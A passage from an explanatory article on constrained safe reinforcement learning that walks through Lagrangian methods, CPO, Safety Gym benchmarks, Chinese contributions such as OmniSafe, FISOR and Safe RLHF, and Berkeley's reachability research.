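# Why constrained safe reinforcement learning became a strength of Chinese academia

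## What is constrained safe reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The rule it uses to choose them is its policy, which today is usually a neural network. Safe RL covers all research that tries to keep an agent from doing harm during training or use. Constrained RL is the part of safe RL that measures harm with a second number, the cost, and sets a limit on it. The agent should get as much reward as it can without exceeding that limit.

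Chinese universities publish many of the algorithms, software libraries and surveys in constrained RL. Most of the field's founding deep-learning papers came from the United States. The two most influential, published in 2017 and 2019, came from the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A robot that delivers parcels along a pavement, for example, must at each moment sense its position and surroundings and set its speed and direction. Its designer rewards it for each parcel delivered, with more reward for faster deliveries, and records a cost whenever it comes too close to a pedestrian. Hurrying raises both the reward and the cost, so the designer has to decide how much cost is tolerable.

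The standard mathematical form for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for what happens next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit, d. With π for the policy, the problem reads:

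maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π, and J_C(π) is the total cost. Both totals usually give less weight to later steps, using a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A designer with several safety concerns can define a separate cost for each, with its own limit.

A simpler method sets no limit on the cost. It multiplies the cost by a fixed penalty weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and trains the agent on the difference. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gave two reasons against this method. Nobody can work out before training which weight will produce the level of safety they want, and even a weight that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure safety during training.

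Experiments support the first complaint. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalised for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A good weight also doesn't carry over from one task to the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of fixed weights on five tasks to find the largest that still left the agent more than 75% of its unpenalised return. That weight was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

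One objection to constrained RL is that it just moves the problem of specifying good behaviour into the cost function. Someone still has to write that function, and a badly written one yields an agent that stays within its limit but is unsafe. Ray and his co-authors replied that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over from task to task better than a reward for assembling one particular product.

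### One robot, two speeds

Suppose the delivery robot can make each trip either fast or slow. A fast trip earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, a slow trip earns 6 at a cost of 1, and the average cost per trip must not exceed 2. Always going fast would break this limit, while always going slow would use only half of it. If the robot goes fast on a fraction p of its trips, its average cost is 1 + 3p and its average reward is 6 + 4p. The limit allows p to be at most 1/3, so the best average reward is about 7.33.

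So the best policy is a random mix, which in an ordinary Markov decision process can be optimal only if several policies tie. For small problems with known probabilities, linear programming finds such mixes directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the unknowns are how often the agent uses each action in each state, both reward and cost become weighted sums of those unknowns. This is impractical for a robot with cameras and a neural network, because the table of states would be far too large and nobody knows the probabilities.

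If the same robot is given a fixed penalty weight w, going fast scores 10 − 4w and going slow scores 6 − w, so the two are equal at w = 4/3. The robot always goes fast if the weight is smaller than that and always goes slow if it is larger. At exactly 4/3, every mix of the two scores 4.67, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one third to any other share. No fixed weight therefore picks out the best policy. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved the same for a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and they argued that such cases are common.

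The number 4/3 has a meaning all the same. Raise the limit from 2 to 3 and the robot can go fast on two trips in three, for a reward of 8.67, which is 4/3 more than before. It is the price of a unit of cost, and mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Lagrangian methods, also known as primal-dual methods, look for this price during training. They let the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost, look at the cost that results, and adjust:

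λ becomes max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

Here η is the step size. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is under it. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at 0, the robot's first seven trips go as follows.

| Trip | λ before | Choice | Reward | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | fast | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | slow | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
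| 4 | 1.5 | slow | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | fast | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | slow | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | slow | 6 | 1 | 1 |

From the second trip on, the robot repeats a cycle of one fast trip and two slow ones. Over each cycle, the cost averages exactly 2 and the reward averages 7.33, the best possible. This works because λ keeps a running total of overspending. Each trip adds half of its excess over the limit to λ, so the total excess is always twice the current λ. Since λ never exceeds 2, the robot never overspends by more than 4 units in total, which over a thousand trips is at most 0.004 units per trip. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability one, and the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks with the step size.

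The same table shows the method's flaw, which is that λ never settles at 4/3 and the robot keeps switching between two policies that are both wrong. Every fast trip has a cost of 4, twice the limit. An engineer who stops training and installs the current policy gets a robot that is always fast or always slow. A smaller step size does not fix this. With η = 0.1, λ eventually stays between 1.3 and 1.5, but the robot still alternates in the same pattern, and it makes seven fast trips before its first slow one instead of two. Calvo-Fullana and his co-authors proposed using a policy that takes λ as an input and continuing to adjust λ after training, so that switching between fast and slow trips keeps the average cost within the limit.

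Neural networks make the swings worse because they take time to relearn, and λ keeps climbing in the meantime. In the patrol problem, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds of training, and the policy switched at about 390,000. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the update rule itself produces overshoot and oscillation. The rule responds only to accumulated error, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, when the cost has already fallen back to the limit. They borrowed a remedy from control engineering, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows another. But *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation near the limit as common, and *LOCU* (2026), which deals with several constraints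 at once, adds that training depends heavily on where λ starts and how fast it moves relative to the policy.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2017, Achiam and his co-authors at Berkeley tried to avoid the swings altogether with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). A Lagrangian method lets the agent break the limit and raises the penalty afterwards, while CPO tries to choose every update so that the next policy already stays within the limit.

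It begins by running the current policy and recording what happens. From these records it estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state, and it does likewise for cost. That allows a forecast for a slightly different policy without running it:

forecast cost = present cost + (average cost advantage of the new policy's actions) / (1 − γ)

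The forecast uses the states that the old policy visited, so it is accurate only if the new policy would visit similar states. CPO therefore limits how much the policy can change in one step. The average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must stay below a small number δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region. CPO searches this region for the policy that has the highest forecast reward while keeping the forecast cost at or below d.

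Even this is too slow to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. The algorithm therefore approximates forecast reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the divergence as a quadratic one, which leaves a small problem with one unknown per constraint plus one more. Solving it gives a Lagrange multiplier, which is computed from scratch at every update. Because the approximations introduce errors, the algorithm then shrinks the step until the constraint appears to hold on the recorded data. Sometimes the errors have already carried the policy so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step in the direction that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward.

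The paper's guarantee concerns the exact form of the update. If the problem has a solution, the new policy satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This bounds the violation at each update; it does not rule violations out. The bound can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, typical enough values, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400, so an ε of just 0.1 would permit an overshoot of 140. The shortcuts of the practical algorithm fall outside the guarantee altogether. Achiam and colleagues knew this and built in a safety margin, by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

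"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In every task, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method used for comparison frequently over- or under-corrected. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method looked safe until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier very high, at 1,000, kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its reward.

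### Safety Gym and its surprise

At the time, each group tested its algorithms on its own tasks, which made results hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered a common benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scores. It runs in a physics simulator and has three robots: Point, which can turn and move on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards (circles on the ground that it should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

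Eighteen of the tasks have constraints and nine do not. By default, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 for any other step. Ray and his co-authors set the cost limit at d = 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps. They compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore costs, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and with Lagrangian versions of both. The averages over all eighteen constrained tasks, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1, are shown below.

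| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept more than three quarters of the return but also about 60% of the excess cost, while the simple Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess. The paper ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so CPO clearly lost. Achiam co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one, and the later paper states that its result contradicts the earlier one. It attributes CPO's failure to approximation errors and infers that the new tasks were harder than those CPO had been tested on before.

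These results call for caution because each figure rests on three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, and this version of CPO lacked the learned safety margin of the original. The winning methods also did poorly with the four-legged Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, although unconstrained PPO easily learned to walk. A robot can stay safe more easily when it barely does its task. Still, the results gave later researchers a shared test with much room for improvement and evidence that a simple method could beat an elaborate one. Chinese groups later built a successor to the test, *Safety Gymnasium*, and a library of algorithms, OmniSafe.

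The simple method is also easy to program. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO can be turned into a constrained algorithm with relatively small changes to the code. Some later work builds on CPO. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), for example, improves the reward first and then projects the result back towards the policies that satisfy the constraint. But Lagrangian methods now dominate among algorithms that learn without a model of their surroundings, according to the review in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Variants based on PPO learn steadily but need a lot of experience. Those based on Soft Actor-Critic need less because they reuse old experience, but their estimates are biased. Augmented variants add a further penalty that pushes the policy harder towards the permitted region. *Provably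 Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. The multiplier rises while the model is over its limit and falls afterwards, as it does for the robot.

### Averages, chances and every moment

The delivery robot's average cost stayed within the limit, but one trip in three had a cost of twice the limit. The owner will hardly mind this if the cost measures tyre wear, but if it measures close calls with pedestrians, the limit should apply to something other than the average.

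*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven ways of writing the safety requirement. The expected-cost form used so far is among the most popular, and CPO is based on it. It is appealing largely because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so a researcher can combine the two with a multiplier and reuse the tools of ordinary RL.

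A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. Suppose the robot's owner accepts a cost above 2 on at most one trip in ten. The robot may then go fast on 10% of trips, and its average reward drops from 7.33 to 6.4. If the owner wants certainty that no trip exceeds the limit, which Wachi and colleagues call an almost-sure constraint, the robot must always go slow and earns 6. Joint chance constraints, which limit the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode, are hard to handle directly. An algorithm can instead limit the expected number of unsafe visits, because the probability of at least one visit never exceeds that number. A limit of 0.05 expected visits guarantees a risk of at most 5%, but Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 is too high to bound the probability at all.

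*Saute RL* (2022) trained agents on a task with the Car robot, and the results show how misleading averages can be. Under CPO, the average cost per episode was about 17, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 53 or more. A Lagrangian version of TRPO had similar results. The paper's own method, which aims at an almost-sure constraint, had an average cost of 0.22 and earned only slightly less reward, 2.81 against 2.91. This is only one task, and the paper was testing its own algorithm, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to tuning.

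A state-wise constraint is a requirement that must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples the maximum torque on a robot's joint, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded even once, the minimum distance between a self-driving car and any obstacle, and the altitude range a drone must stay within. Learning alone handles such constraints badly, because an agent that learns from its mistakes has to violate the constraints in order to learn from doing so. Engineers often add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action before the robot takes it.

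Others have tried to extend the multiplier to this case by using a second neural network to give every state its own λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the oscillation tends to be worse than with a single multiplier, and that the network can heavily penalise safe states close to a hazard because it generalises between similar inputs.

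## What have Chinese research groups contributed?

In 2023, a group at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym, the field's common test, and the code for constrained algorithms that came with it. OpenAI had released both in 2019, but it has not maintained the code for its four algorithms, which runs on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. The software that connects Safety Gym to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates after 2021, so the test became awkward to install. Members of the Peking University group have since applied constraints to language models and robots. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Tsinghua University have led work on new algorithms.

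### Shared software

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presented a library of constrained algorithms built to a common design. All ten authors were at Peking University. The appendix lists 33 algorithms, counting variants separately, so the Lagrangian method appears several times, combined with PPO, TRPO, Soft Actor-Critic and others. Thirteen of the 33 learn only from experience gathered with the current policy, as CPO does. Three reuse old experience, seven learn a model of their surroundings, and four learn from recorded data alone. The other six change the problem itself, for instance by ending an episode once the agent has broken the limit.

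Such different algorithms can share code because the library uses wrappers and adapters. A wrapper sits between the algorithm and the simulator and handles routine tasks such as restarting an episode. An adapter translates the problem into the form an algorithm requires. To replace the usual limit on average cost with the stricter formulation of *Saute RL*, a user swaps one adapter for another and changes little else. The library can also speed up training by running several copies of an agent in parallel and synchronising their networks at intervals.

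Ji and colleagues checked OmniSafe's code by comparing its unconstrained algorithms with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO earned the highest average reward in four of six running and swimming tasks. In one of the other two, it came last, with 3,507 points against 6,299 and 5,075. These results are decent evidence that the underlying code works, but they don't test how it handles constraints. To check the constrained algorithms, Ji and colleagues relied on reproducing the original papers' results.

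Largely the same people built *Safety Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym. It keeps the three old robots and adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant". In its new velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving fast but must stay under a speed limit. *Safety Gymnasium* also adds more realistic scenes for agents that see through a camera, and tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. In another set of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a forefinger joint that could turn 20 degrees either way must stay within 10.

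The authors tested 16 algorithms on 54 of these environments, using a second library, SafePO. They published detailed scores for eight single-agent constrained algorithms on six velocity tasks and 20 navigation tasks similar to those in Safety Gym. The counts below show the number of tasks in which each algorithm's average cost exceeded the limit of 25.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) |
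|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| CUP (described below) | 9 | 0 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 11 | 0 |
| Projection-based CPO | 11 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| RCPO, another Lagrangian method | 13 | 0 |
| FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO | 13 | 1 |

The velocity tasks are close to solved. PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than plain PPO there, but earned 45% less reward. The navigation tasks, where the layout changes at random, are harder, and every algorithm exceeded the cost limit in at least six of them. PPO-Lagrangian did so least often, which fits the earlier finding that a simple multiplier can beat CPO, but TRPO-Lagrangian did no better than CPO this time. PPO-Lagrangian also stayed within the limit partly by doing little. In six of the 14 navigation tasks where it kept to the limit, it earned less than a tenth of plain PPO's reward.

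The benchmark also measured how costs changed during training. PPO-Lagrangian's costs were far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's. Adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, a fix Stooke and his co-authors took from control engineering, made very unsafe periods rarer.

One comparison is good evidence for the value of shared software. The researchers ran their own and other people's implementations of several algorithms on the same tasks. On a task where a car must press buttons, their version of CPO had a cost of 1.75 times the limit, and OpenAI's version 3.65 times. For FOCOPS, their version had a cost of 1.21 times the limit and the original code 6.02 times, though the original code also earned far more reward. A researcher who compares a new algorithm with somebody else's implementation of an old one may largely be measuring differences in programming.

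All of this happens in simulation. The researchers acknowledged that the results may not transfer to real machines and that they had left out constraints specific to working alongside people.

### Improve, then project

Each CPO update is meant to raise reward while staying within the limit. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) splits the update in two. The paper lists Zhejiang University first, and the corresponding author, Gang Pan, works there. Other authors were at Peking University, Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, Zhejiang University City College and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

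The first step of constrained update projection (CUP) ignores the limit. It looks for the policy that maximises

average reward advantage − α × √(divergence from the old policy)

The second term discourages large changes and so does the work of CPO's trust region. The result may well be unsafe. The second step then looks for the policy closest to that result which satisfies

forecast cost + β × √(divergence from the old policy) ≤ d

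The β term is a safety margin that widens as the new policy moves away from the old one.

In the delivery robot example, the average cost is 1 + 3p, where p is the fraction of trips on which the robot goes fast, and the limit is 2. Suppose the robot now goes fast on 20% of trips, at an average cost of 1.6. Fast trips earn more, so the first step might increase the share to 50%, raising the average cost to 2.5. The second step finds the nearest acceptable policy, which is to go fast on a third of trips, or slightly fewer with the margin.

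Projection-based CPO already worked in this order, but it replaces the reward and cost functions with simpler approximations, and each update involves the inverse of a very large matrix. CUP uses only gradients, the standard tool for training neural networks. The ordinary Lagrangian method uses a multiplier to weigh cost against reward. CUP also has a Lagrange multiplier, adjusted by the usual rule, but uses it to weigh cost against distance from the improved policy.

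Yang and colleagues also derived a more general guarantee than CPO's and showed that CPO's is a special case. The new guarantee covers generalised advantage estimation, which CPO's did not. Programmers usually use this technique to estimate an action's advantage, blending short-range and long-range forecasts to reduce noise. However, the new bound on how far a policy can exceed its safety limit grows with the number of possible states, and a robot with continuously varying joint angles has infinitely many. The bound gives no usable number for such a robot, so the case for CUP has to rest on experiments.

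The authors ran it on five simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. The table gives the averages for CUP, CPO and FOCOPS, with each task's cost limit in brackets.

| Task | CUP return / cost | CPO return / cost | FOCOPS return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,744 / 99.1 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 1,663 / 101.3 |
| Hopper (83) | 2,026 / 80.0 | 876 / 76.6 | 1,688 / 102.3 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 33.4 / 23.3 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 28.2 / 26.5 |
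| Humanoid (20) | 1,067 / 19.9 | 327 / 26.1 | 543 / 20.0 |
| Humanoid in a circle (50) | 769 / 48.2 | 238 / 43.6 | 713 / 47.7 |

CUP stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and achieved the highest return in four. In the fifth, the swimmer task, PPO-Lagrangian and projection-based CPO achieved slightly higher returns, but their costs were two to three times the limit. No other method stayed within the limit in more than two tasks.

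CUP did worse in the larger benchmark of the following year. It again stayed within every speed limit, but it exceeded the cost limit in nine of the 20 navigation tasks, and in two of them its cost was more than five times the limit. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both papers, so bias against CUP is unlikely to explain the difference. The algorithm seems good at keeping a body below a given speed but unreliable at steering around obstacles. *CSPO* (2026) still describes CUP's two steps in an appendix.

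### Learning from recordings, with zero violations as the aim

CUP limits only an average, and because it learns by acting, it makes mistakes during training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve both problems. Its method, FISOR, learns entirely from recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour and aims to satisfy the constraint at every moment. Most of the researchers were at Tsinghua University, some in its School of Vehicle and Mobility, and others were at the University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

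Setting the cost limit to zero works badly because a learned estimate of future cost is almost never exactly zero, even in a safe state, so nearly every state appears forbidden. FISOR instead uses a quantity that can be negative. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, and let h be 0.5 minus its distance from the wall in metres. When the robot is three metres away, h is −2.5. If it is moving slowly enough to stop one metre from the wall, the highest h it has to reach is −0.5, so it can stay safe. If it is moving so fast that it can stop only 0.2 metres away, the highest h it has to reach is +0.3. No policy can then keep it from breaking the half-metre limit, even though it hasn't broken it yet.

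The feasible value of a state is this worst future h under the best possible policy. States with a value of zero or less form the feasible region, where safety is still possible. The idea comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. FISOR learns the value by repeatedly moving its estimate for each recorded state and action towards

(1 − γ) × h(now) + γ × max(h(now), value of the next state)

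The value of the next state depends on the best action available there. When the network learns only from recorded data, it may wrongly rate an action that nobody tried as very safe. FISOR therefore considers only recorded actions and fits its estimate with an asymmetric error. At the setting used in the paper, an action safer than the current estimate gets nine times the weight of an equally distant one that is less safe, which lowers the estimate towards the values of the safest actions in the data.

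The policy then learns to imitate the recordings selectively. In a feasible state, it excludes any action that would lead out of the feasible region and, among the rest, favours those that earn more reward. In an infeasible state, it disregards reward and favours the actions that most reduce the violation. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learns these preferences and turns random noise into actions. To act, the agent generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

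Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from a standard collection of recorded data, with cost limits of 5 or 10 per episode. It stayed under the limit in all 26. CPQ, the best of the six other methods, did so in 13. Nine of those 13 were driving tasks, in which it earned slightly negative rewards. Plain imitation and a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit in every task.

Removing FISOR's rule for infeasible states raised its cost in one button-pressing task from 0.58 to 6.53 times the limit. Replacing the feasible value with an ordinary estimate of future cost lowered a car-driving agent's score from 0.73 to −0.33.

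The abstract's claim that FISOR "can guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks" is too strong. The test was whether average cost stayed under a small limit. The published average rounded to zero in only seven tasks, and in one of the others it was about 9 per episode. FISOR's caution also lowered its scores. In a group of eight running and circling tasks, it averaged 0.39, against 0.72 for plain imitation, which on average incurred more than ten times the permitted cost. The authors add that performance could suffer when there is little recorded data. Still, FISOR kept within the limit far more consistently than any rival, and it used the same settings in every task.

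### Several agents, and practice in imagination

When several robots learn together, a step that is safe for one may become unsafe because another has changed its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), or MACPO, extends CPO to this case. It updates the agents one at a time in random order, and each update takes account of the ones before it. Each agent has its own costs and falls back on a recovery step if it can't find an acceptable update. In theory, this bounds the cost, but *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that sampling errors and approximations mean that updates to neural networks don't guarantee safety on every run.

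In published scores for seven velocity tasks in Safety Gymnasium, MACPO exceeded the cost limit in four, though never by more than 30%, while a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it in all seven. MACPO also needs a lot of experience to learn. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft. In one scenario, MACPO won no battles after 100,000 interactions, but won 99% after five million, with a cost near zero. In another, it still won none after millions of interactions. The paper's own method won 82% of those battles after 100,000 interactions, although its cost was well above the limit of zero.

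That newer method needs less experience from the environment because it trains inside a learned simulation, or world model. *SafeDreamer* (2023) had already combined such a model with a Lagrange multiplier for a single agent. The agent records what happens when it acts, trains a network to predict the consequences of actions, and improves its policy on sequences that the network generates. Collisions in these sequences do no harm, but the algorithm collects its first records by acting at random, so some mistakes still happen outside the world model.

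### From robots to language models

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when somebody asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023), treated this conflict as a constrained problem. Several of the team had also built OmniSafe.

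Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness ranking and a cost model on the harmlessness ranking and safety marks. The cost model was trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. They then trained the chatbot to maximise reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on average cost. They would have preferred a limit on every answer, but considered that hard to achieve with RL. Under an average limit, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones, just as the delivery robot's slow trips offset its fast ones.

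They started with Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters, and ran three rounds of collecting judgements and training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original.

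Three rounds of fresh data would probably have improved the model under other training rules too, so a comparison with fixed penalty weights is better evidence for the multiplier itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the best weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

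The study covered only single questions and answers, and it used a model that was already dated when the paper appeared. Later work has mostly focused on its lack of theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticizes it for offering no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes two provably convergent algorithms that allow for conversations of any length and need no separate reward model.

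### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to fetch a cup, and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained RL to these models. They specify safety requirements, deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour, and then train the model under constraints to avoid it. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, the cost of safety violations fell by 83.58% in tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, while task performance rose by 3.85%.

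Four of SafeVLA's seven authors had worked on OmniSafe. Ji, Dai and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both of those papers as well as CUP, Safety Gymnasium and Safe RLHF. Good work also comes from elsewhere, FISOR being one example, but a large part of the best-known Chinese output in this field comes from one circle of collaborators. Any explanation of it as a national strength has to account for that concentration.

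*VLSA* (2025) makes a familiar criticism of training like SafeVLA's, arguing that it makes safety a soft objective because nothing stops a trained robot from crossing a boundary during operation. It proposes a separate layer that needs no further training and enforces explicit constraints while the robot operates. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps constrained training but adds a world model that generates video, so that the robot model can learn from predicted safety costs.

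*ShieldVLA* (2026) drops the Lagrangian approach, arguing that it often either leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It instead uses reachability mathematics, as FISOR does, to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. If so, training focuses on the task, but near unsafe states it focuses on recovery. A second AI model scores how dangerous the scenes are, so costs don't have to be labeled by hand. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports a safety cost 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's and a task success rate 0.13 higher.

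## How does this compare with Berkeley, CMU, DeepMind and Mila?

FISOR and ShieldVLA both estimate whether a robot can still avoid an accident. Control engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of the mathematics for this, and Berkeley researchers also published the learning rule that FISOR uses. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have worked on constraints too. Of these four Western institutions, only DeepMind fits fairly well with one explanation for China's strength, which is that groups like these founded the subject and then moved on to other kinds of AI safety while Chinese groups stayed.

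### Berkeley

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from an accident to find the states from which no controller can guarantee avoiding it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. Any state in which they are closer counts as a failure. The dangerous states also include those in which the aircraft are still far enough apart, but nothing the first aircraft's pilot does can guarantee that they will stay so.

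The calculation treats the second aircraft as an opponent that is trying to cause a collision and sees each of the first pilot's moves as it happens. Wind can be modelled as the opponent too. It doesn't react to pilots, but every manoeuvre has a worst possible gust, so a controller that stays safe against the opponent can cope with any gust up to the assumed strength. Each state gets a score based on its distance from failure, and a differential equation determines the best score the controller can guarantee from that state. The sign of that guaranteed score shows whether the state is safe, and the solution also gives the action that keeps it safe.

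Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared on dry pavement and 1 on wet. It needs 1 metre to stop on dry pavement and 2 metres on wet. If the pavement might be wet, the robot is already in the dangerous set when a pedestrian is 1.5 metres ahead, even though it has not hit anyone and would stop in time on dry pavement.

This example has only two variables, speed and distance. Computers traditionally solve the equation on a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables.

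Researchers can use reachability to supervise a robot while it learns. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let a small drone learn to fly up and down close to the ground. The learning algorithm could choose any action inside the safe set, and the safe controller took over at the boundary. The drone learned to fly without ever crashing, even though the safety calculation treated it as a single moving point.

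Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. To test this, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. Their system compared the drone's actual motion with the model's predictions and, when they disagreed, kept the drone away from the region where the model was unreliable. Without that check, the fan could cause a crash even if the safe controller worked as designed.

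In 2019, Jaime Fisac, Claire Tomlin and others at Berkeley replaced the grid with RL. An agent learns the score from experience, using the rule that FISOR later adapted to recorded data. Each update is a weighted average of two terms. The first is the present h, and the second is the larger of h and the lowest value reachable at the next step. The discount factor γ is the weight on the second term. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the rule needs γ because repeated updates without it are not guaranteed to bring a wrong estimate any closer to the right one.

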